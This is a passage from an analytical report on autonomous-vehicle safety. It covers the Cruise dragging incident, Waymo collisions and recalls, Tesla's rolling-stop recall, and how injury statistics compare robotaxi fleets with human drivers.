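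Up to this point, a different objective might have changed little, because the car had almost no time to act. The lidar's object detection was no longer picking up the woman, and the software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, causing serious, avoidable injuries.

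Pulling over is usually sensible after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second collision, and its passengers may have to get out among moving vehicles. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, though, the right action depends on where she is, because she may be under the car, and any movement could injure her further.

Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found three errors in the software: it had lost the woman's location, identified the wrong part of the car as the point of impact, and misjudged the car's own position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so had the software placed it correctly, there would have been much less reason to move. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. According to Fox Business, the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify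 or track them, and Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

This was a correct rule applied to a false picture of the street, so a heavier penalty for injuring pedestrians would not have helped.

Acting only on the most likely explanation of an impact is a design choice. A planner could instead have allowed for the possibility that its picture of the scene was wrong. Suppose that, after losing track of a pedestrian at the moment of impact, it puts the chance that she is under the car at 1 per cent. If dragging her is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, moving has an expected harm of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 1 for staying put, so the car should stay where it is. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning produces the low braking thresholds for people.

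CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports Exponent's view that an alert human driver would have realised that some kind of impact had occurred. Cruise had staff who could help its cars remotely, but the software chose the manoeuvre without them, and the dragging was probably over too quickly for them to prevent it. The Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted by The Autopian, records that one remote worker saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Fortune (2024) notes that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

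The commissioned reports also have limits as evidence. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Koopman (2024), whose safety analysis is based on the two reports, notes that Exponent's was published with redactions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The technical findings are still fairly credible, because they attribute the worst part of the accident to Cruise's own software. Cruise said it had updated the software to address the causes.

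### Santa Monica, before the child appeared

The Waymo case is different because there is no sign so far that the software lost or mislabelled anyone. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a robotaxi dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica and drove on with no one inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth car, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

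The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if both figures are right, the faster reaction made a large difference. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the initial speed of about 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

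Waymo's comparison assumes both drivers approach at the same speed, so it measures how well the car reacted but not whether it should have been going that fast. A careful human who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have slowed down before the girl appeared. A car that began braking at about 16 mph would have stopped just short of her over the same braking distance, because √(17² − 6²) is 15.9.

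The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the collision. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and near school zones, including whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

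The collision happened in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible, but a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently. The preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed in the slower zone.

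The official accounts also differ on where the girl came from. NHTSA describes a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, working from video, describes cars queuing at a stop sign. Waymo's mandatory crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, refers to vehicles stopped in the opposing lane, which fits the NTSB's account. In either case, stopped vehicles blocked the robotaxi's view, and children could have been getting out of them.

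Neither agency had announced a conclusion by early November 2026. The NTSB still listed the case as open in September and had not determined a probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (9 November 2026) mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation without giving a result.

NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars map school zones, how they detect children and groups of children, and what decisions led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but leaves the answers blank, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's planner slows the car in case there are children it hasn't detected, or how much delay it allows to protect them. Calculating a safe speed near hidden pedestrians requires someone to decide how much risk to allow.

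### From one crash to a rate

A case report can establish that a particular chain of errors is possible, and the logs often show which error to fix, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the chain occurs. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, which gives a rate of one death in about 50,000 trips. The standard 95 per cent interval for a rare event observed once runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be anywhere from one death in about 2 million trips to one in about 9,000.

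Even that range depends on a biased choice of route. Uber tested on five routes in the Tempe area, as well as in other cities, and this one is singled out only because someone died on it. NHTSA's opening document on Santa Monica lists one incident and an estimated 3,067 vehicles but no mileage, so readers can't calculate even a crude rate per mile from it.

Investigations also begin with harm, so they miss a rule's benefits. The Tempe report explains how a one-second delay could keep a car from slowing for a pedestrian. It does not count how often the delay prevented needless braking for false alarms, or estimate how many people in following cars avoided injury as a result. An engineer deciding whether to keep such a delay at 45 mph would need those numbers too.

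## What recall filings reveal about weights and priorities

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in vehicles on American roads has to file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the vehicles and the remedy. For self-driving cars, these recall filings are the closest the public gets to seeing the objective a deployed system follows, because the company explains in its own words why its software moved the car dangerously. The recalled cars usually don't have to be brought in. Waymo, for example, owns every car it recalls and sends the cars new software.

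The filings contain no weights. At best they show that the software ranked one thing above another in some situation, but not by how much. The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on poles, school buses and work zones, so readers have to infer it from Waymo's descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The crash injured nobody and did some damage to the car. Waymo recalled 672 cars, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) it listed four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

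1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
2. Perception gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't explain the score, but a planner needs something like it so that the car doesn't brake for every leaf and plastic bag.

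Perception must have detected the pole for it to be scored, so more reliable detection would not have prevented this crash. Suppose a planner loses 2 points for giving up a stopping place and loses points equal to an object's damage score for hitting it. A plastic bag scores 0.1 and a pole should score 500. If the pole also gets 0.1, the planner drives into it even when the estimated probability that it is there is 100%.

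A hard edge on the map would probably have kept the car away from the pole whatever the pole's score, because it marks where the drivable surface ends. With no edge on the map and no other object nearby, only the score could have kept the car away from it. This also suggests how the fault could survive testing, since wherever the map had an edge, the car would have stayed clear of the pole whether the pole's score was 0.1 or 500.

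Waymo does not state whether the score measures damage to the object or harm to the car and its occupants. A slow car barely marks a utility pole, so a low score could be accurate if it measures damage to the pole. The mistake would then be leaving out harm to the car. If the score measures harm to the car or its occupants, the score itself was wrong. The filing is consistent with both readings, which imply different objectives.

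The perception program, which is supposed to describe the street, assigned the score. It therefore contained at least part of the value judgement about how much a collision matters, and an engineer who audited only the planner's weights would have missed it.

By 3 June, Waymo had updated the software in every affected car to respond better to poles, and by 6 June every car was using a map with the missing edges added. The map change helps only at poles Waymo's mappers have dealt with, while the software change should help at any pole.

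### Making way for a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December and explained how this happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

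Waymo designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the path. This feature was older, but cars began leaving too early only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It then sometimes wrongly calculated that the car was blocking someone.

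With invented numbers, suppose that blocking a priority vehicle costs 10 points and driving past a stopped school bus costs 2. If q is the predicted chance that the car is blocking someone, it moves off when

10q > 2

The old prediction method gives a q of 0.1, so the penalty for waiting is 1 point and the car stays. The new method gives 0.3, so the penalty is 3 points and the car leaves, even though neither weight has changed. The weights were in the wrong order from the start, but this had no effect while q stayed below 0.2. Waymo's planner may not add up points like this, but any system that lets a prediction trigger a priority can fail in the same way. A developer can look for the fault by giving the planner false predictions, such as a q of 1, and checking that the car still waits.

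Waymo wrote the priority to keep buses and other priority vehicles moving, and the children getting on and off the bus bore the risk. The trade-off was between two groups of third parties and did not favour the car's passengers.

Waymo pointed out that no collisions had occurred and that the car's sensors could still detect people while it passed a bus. Detecting people makes a collision less likely, but the duty to stop also protects children whom a driver cannot see yet. In the Santa Monica collision, the car hit a girl even though, by Waymo's account, it detected her as soon as she began to emerge.

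Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed software that no longer ranked getting out of the way above waiting for a school bus. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had by then listed 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of the 19 came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the problem. The district's letter about the passes dates from November, so some of the five may have happened while Waymo was still installing the update.

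On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The Straits Times reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year, so most incidents could have happened after it even if the rate dropped sharply. NHTSA did not give the count or mileage needed to calculate a rate. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, especially over a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

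### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

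The car waited and sent a query, then acted on a false answer. Nothing in this account suggests that it moved to get out of the bus's way. Even if the November update had completely corrected the ranking, it might not have prevented this.

A planner could treat the worker's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose that the car puts the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2 times in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

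(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

That is still more than 15 per cent, and waiting a few more seconds does very little harm, so the car should stay or ask again. Cars would then sometimes sit behind a bus whose signals really were off, which the workers are there partly to prevent. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March 2026, and the account includes no reason for the worker's answer.

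### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Waymo's filing on freeway work zones comes closest to describing a planner that protects one group at another's expense. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, Waymo wrote that its cars might enter a work zone and drive through it at speed because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failed to recognise the zone, or both.

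The filing describes 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

For the six Phoenix entries, the filing gives little support for the idea that the cars protected themselves and their passengers by driving at road workers, because Waymo says only that the cars did not recognise the closures. For the seven Bay Area entries, however, Waymo repeats the "and/or".

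The phrase matters because the two faults can produce the same movement. Let r be the planner's confidence that a lane is closed for construction, W the cost it assigns to entering such a lane, and H the cost of the hazard in the lane it is already using. It enters the closed lane when

r × W < H

Suppose that H is 1. A planner that gives road workers a large weight, with W at 100, will still enter a closed lane if the software is only 0.5 per cent confident that the lane is closed, because the penalty for entering is then 0.5. A planner that gives them almost no weight, with W at 0.5, will enter even if the software is certain that the lane is closed, because the penalty is again 0.5. You couldn't tell the two cases apart from a video of the car, but you could from its logs, which should contain r.

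In the 17 June version of its NHTSA filing, Waymo said only that the remedy would improve performance around work zones. In the amended version of 2 July, it wrote that the new software recognises the zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo would have had little reason to change the ranking if recognition had been the only problem, so the ranking was probably at fault in at least some of the entries. Waymo may, however, have changed it only as a precaution.

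Waymo does not name the other hazards, so it is unclear whom the ranking protected. Swerving away from a merging lorry mainly protects the car's occupants, while swerving away from a motorcyclist or a stranded driver mainly protects that person.

The occupants didn't necessarily benefit either. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade said that a Waymo car he was riding in with his fiancée that May sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. He remembered thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." Work zones contain barriers and heavy machinery, which endanger passengers as well as workers. If the planner prioritized passengers' safety, its estimate of where they would be safe was wrong.

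The filing shows that Waymo thinks its software may have ranked work zones too low, but it isn't evidence that Waymo's cars value their passengers above road workers.

### Back on the freeway

Waymo stopped its driverless freeway trips in May, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every driverless car had the update.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were making a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. This usually creates a gap in which crews can clear debris or a crash ahead.

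A planner that gains points for progress could favor passing a slow patrol car to reach the empty road beyond it. This would endanger people ahead whom the car's sensors may not be able to detect yet. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes the improvement as applying only where the car detects that it may be in a work zone. A moving traffic break may have no cones or signs, so the improvement may not have applied there.

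On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present. It noted that the latest incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the order will stand until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the company also suspended freeway service in other states, the second such pause since the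 service began in 2025.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filings on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a spokesman for the department dated the Burlingame entries to 5 November, so the three incidents on 9 November may be a separate group or the same entries under another date.

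The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, an officer had waved a Waymo car to a stop at a junction on 8 May. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The software apparently dropped the instruction to stop once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. In both cases the software lost information it had already gathered, and no penalty for collisions would have restored it. Waymo finished installing the update for its fault on 6 November.

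Press accounts differ on the size of the November recalls. AutoSpies gives 4,488 cars, covering Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, cites a report of 3,871. The June filing, which covers only the fifth generation, has the same number, so the 3,871 may have been carried over from it by mistake.

### A rolling stop by design

Tesla's rolling-stop recall of January 2022 is different because Tesla's engineers had chosen the dangerous behaviour. The filing, 22V-037, covered 53,822 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving. Tesla had programmed the software to let a car roll past a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph.

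Tesla allowed this only when the driver had switched the function on, every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a clear enough view. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function, and removed it with a software update.

The occupants gained a smoother and slightly faster trip. Much of the risk fell on people near the junction whom the software had not detected, because the conditions protected only those it had. A full stop gives the software more time to detect people it has missed. These may include people waiting at the kerb, since the research detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues audited were worse at detecting people standing with their legs together.

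Because engineers had written the function and its conditions explicitly, regulators could object to it and Tesla could switch it off. Both are harder with a network trained on human driving. Many people roll through stop signs, so the network could learn to do the same without any engineer choosing it, and there would be no separate function to remove. Developers would have to find the behaviour in tests and then change the training examples or add a check on the network's output.

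### Patches and operating limits

Waymo's remedies are either patches, which change what the software does in a dangerous situation, or operating limits, which keep cars away from situations that may be dangerous. Incidents continued after several of these remedies.

| Fault | Remedy | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | Patch, complete by 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
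| Entering freeway work zones | Freeway restrictions and operating changes after the April 2026 entries | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Entering freeway work zones | Freeway pause in May, then patch and operating changes in June | Closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Driving into flooded lanes | Weather limits and new maps by 20 April 2026 | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |

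In a recall over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on faster roads its cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Stopping abruptly on a fast road endangers people in the cars behind, while driving into water can make the car lose control. The planner may therefore have been weighing one risk against the other, though Waymo does not say whether it was.

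While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it tightened the weather conditions in which its cars could drive and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. A limit based on weather and maps helps only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood. Keeping every car off every freeway is a cruder limit, but it doesn't require such a forecast. It also works before anyone knows the cause of the fault, which is useful when the company can describe the cause only as one thing "and/or" another.

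To fix a fault with a patch, a company must first diagnose it correctly. Waymo's school-bus patch dealt with a priority the company had identified, but the remote worker's mistake also led to the same illegal pass. The number of illegal passes after the patch therefore measures how well Waymo's cars and staff handle school buses overall, not whether the patch corrected the ranking. In its query, NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents.

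The later freeway incidents make it similarly hard to tell how much the June patch helped. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, so its cars probably encountered more closures in the autumn than in the spring. AutoSpies' list of incidents begins on 1 October, about three months after every car had the new software. If the list is complete, the patch may have worked for most of the summer, or the filing may cover only incidents from October onwards. Measuring the patch's effect would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

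Patches can reach a whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in two weeks, but a fault can spread just as fast. The August 2025 release gave the whole driverless fleet the same fault around school buses, and on 18 May seven cars entered work zones in one metropolitan area. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, whereas cars with identical software are likely to repeat the mistake until someone intervenes. This is a reason to release software to a few cars first, and to stop the whole fleet from using a road after the first car wrongly enters a work zone there.

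Operating limits can move risk from one group to another, which a recall filing doesn't show. Barring driverless cars from freeways protects road workers there, but Waymo still runs its taxis on surface streets, so some trips that would have used a freeway now pass crosswalks and cycle lanes. In an invented example, a freeway trip has an expected harm of 3 units to road workers and 1 to pedestrians and cyclists, while the same trip on surface streets has 0 and 2. The ban then halves the total harm but doubles the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. If the freeway harm to workers were only 0.5, the ban would increase the total. California's regulator had good reason to act after cars repeatedly entered zones where people were working, but no published figures show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

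## What injury statistics show about who bears the risk

To find out whether a fleet protects people outside its cars as well as its passengers, researchers have to count injuries over many millions of miles and estimate how many human drivers would have caused on the same streets. The counts have to be adjusted for distance driven. The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

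### Where the 82 and 95 per cent come from

In November 2026, press reports repeated Waymo's claims that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer serious ones. Both figures come from the safety page on Waymo's website, which covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026.

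Waymo counts a crash as injury-causing if it hurts anyone, inside the robotaxi or outside it, whoever is at fault. A crash is serious if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
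|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious or fatal | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals are based on Waymo's counts and treat the human estimate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, all three groups of vulnerable road users fare much better than they do with human drivers. The order of the three groups means little, because the intervals overlap and a few crashes can change the percentages. In the previous edition, which covered the period to March, Waymo (2026) reported 84 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

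The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures, but the journal's reviewers did not check those figures. Waymo publishes the crash lists and mileage, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

### Two ways to build a human benchmark

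Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make two adjustments.

The first correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this step, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. They don't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons against Waymo.

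The second adjustment is for location. Suppose that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3. A robotaxi that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5, which is what human drivers would average on its mix of streets. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day in this way, because the mileage records give only yearly averages.

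*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from IIHS, which also ran the night-time braking tests. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Because operators had to report even tiny scrapes to NHTSA, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent.

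On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89). The team had submitted the study to a journal but still labelled it a preprint in July 2026. The study is independent of Waymo's benchmark but relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and two of its three authors had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such comparisons.

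The 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports for San Francisco depends heavily on which area the human benchmark covers. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of only 1.5, so most of the difference probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on the busiest streets. That comparison is fair for a taxi service that works on those streets. Against the IIHS benchmark, the reduction is 76 per cent, based on only five Waymo injury crashes.

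The two sources also disagree about cyclists. IIHS counted three bicycle crashes, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's figures imply a ratio of 0.14 for injuries to cyclists, which is below that range. The benchmarks can explain much of this difference, since a wide urban area includes suburbs where few people cycle. Teoh and colleagues note that companies also report very minor contacts with vulnerable road users that police would rarely record. Their study included one pedestrian crash and one motorcyclist crash, so it could not establish a benefit for either group. The evidence that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists benefited therefore comes mostly from Waymo's own analysis.

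A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" than human drivers, who can be impaired or drowsy. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average doesn't make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that its benchmark measures the change from current conditions, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

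### Damage to property

Insurance claims show no sign that Waymo's planner protects property at people's expense. If it did, property damage might fall much further than injuries. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for the general driving population, and bodily-injury claims 92 per cent lower. Compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

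These are claims against the operator's insurance, so they depend partly on who was liable and leave out some of the harm in crashes that other drivers caused. Tow counts aren't a reliable measure either, because operators tow cars whose sensors have lost their calibration, even if the bodywork is barely scratched. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the self-driving car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

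### A larger share of a smaller total

Suppose a city replaces its human drivers with robotaxis. Injuries to occupants fall from 100 a year to 10, and injuries to pedestrians fall from 20 to 10. Both groups are safer, but the pedestrians' share of injuries rises from one sixth to one half.

The city can't tell from the totals whether the planner struck a good balance, because it has statistics only for the planner it got. The engineers might have been able to install another planner that injured 12 occupants and 5 pedestrians, which is two more occupants and five fewer pedestrians. Both planners would injure far fewer people in each group than human drivers, so a comparison with human drivers would make either look like a success for everyone.

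Pedestrians' larger share of injuries does not prove that the objective favours occupants, either. Car bodies and airbags protect occupants in collisions that would badly injure a pedestrian. Software may also be better at avoiding junction crashes than at avoiding a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, whatever weight its designers give to harm to each group.

Among crashes that set off an airbag, a larger share of Waymo's did so only in other people's vehicles than would be expected with human drivers. Crashes that set off airbags in the robotaxi itself were 95 per cent below the expected rate, at 0.05 per million miles instead of 1.06. Crashes that set off airbags in any vehicle were 82 per cent below it, at 0.29 instead of 1.61. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes that set off airbags only in another vehicle, which was about 56 per cent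 lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.55. These crashes make up more than four-fifths of Waymo's total, compared with a third of the human total. The results are approximate because Waymo gives no Atlanta figure for its own airbags.

The main reason is probably that other drivers run into the robotaxis. In a rear-end collision, the front airbags of the car behind are the ones likely to go off. Jang compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. In crashes above a set level of severity, the ratio was 0.12, or about one to eight. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit.

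A car that brakes for no reason would also have a low ratio, because other drivers would run into it. IIHS can partly test for this because it has mileage data. It found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. Needless braking may still cause some of these crashes, but the figures don't suggest that it has made them more common overall.

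By contrast, crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up a smaller share of Waymo's injury crashes (13 per cent) than of those expected of human drivers (about 20 per cent). Neither this difference nor the airbag figures prove that the cars' objective is fair or unfair.

### Cars with nobody inside

An empty car has no occupants to injure, so occupant injuries fall without any change in how the car drives. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety raised this objection, according to The Verge Today. The IIHS data support it, since the robotaxi was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes.

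In Jang's analysis, someone was hurt in 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars and 28 per cent of driverless crashes. Among driverless crashes with people on board, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that its airbags go off with or without passengers. This is a good answer for pedestrians, because an empty car endangers them as much as a full one. It is weaker for occupants, because Waymo doesn't publish a separate injury rate for them. NHTSA's form records only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

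Robotaxis also put pedestrians at risk when they drive without passengers. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. The 271 million miles would then replace only half that distance in trips people would have driven themselves. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes should therefore be compared with about 47, not 93. That is a reduction of 85 per cent, which is smaller than the headline figure.

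### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, like Waymo, claim their self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Outsiders can't check those claims as they can Waymo's because, according to Teoh and colleagues, other operators publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues counted 53 Zoox crashes, ten of them possibly police-reportable. Ten such crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles but a very good one over 50 million. The study, whose data end in 2024, doesn't list Tesla separately.

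Jang's analysis compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can include every operator that files reports. Without mileage, however, it cannot show whether any operator crashes more or less often than people do. Waymo's record is also a poor guide to its competitors' records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found more crashes per mile for Cruise than for Waymo. Its crash data also include collisions with cyclists in the multi-vehicle category, so readers cannot identify harm to cyclists separately.

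NHTSA's reporting order does not apply to robotaxi services in China. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* uses news reports from 2015 to 2025, but it covers cars with driver assistance, and distraction and speeding by their drivers were common causes of the crashes. News reports also over-represent dramatic crashes and do not include the distance driven, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for robotaxis run by Baidu or any other company.

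### Deaths, freeways and work zones

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in M miles is e^(−rM). To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is below r, it has to drive without a fatal crash for

M = −ln(0.05) / r

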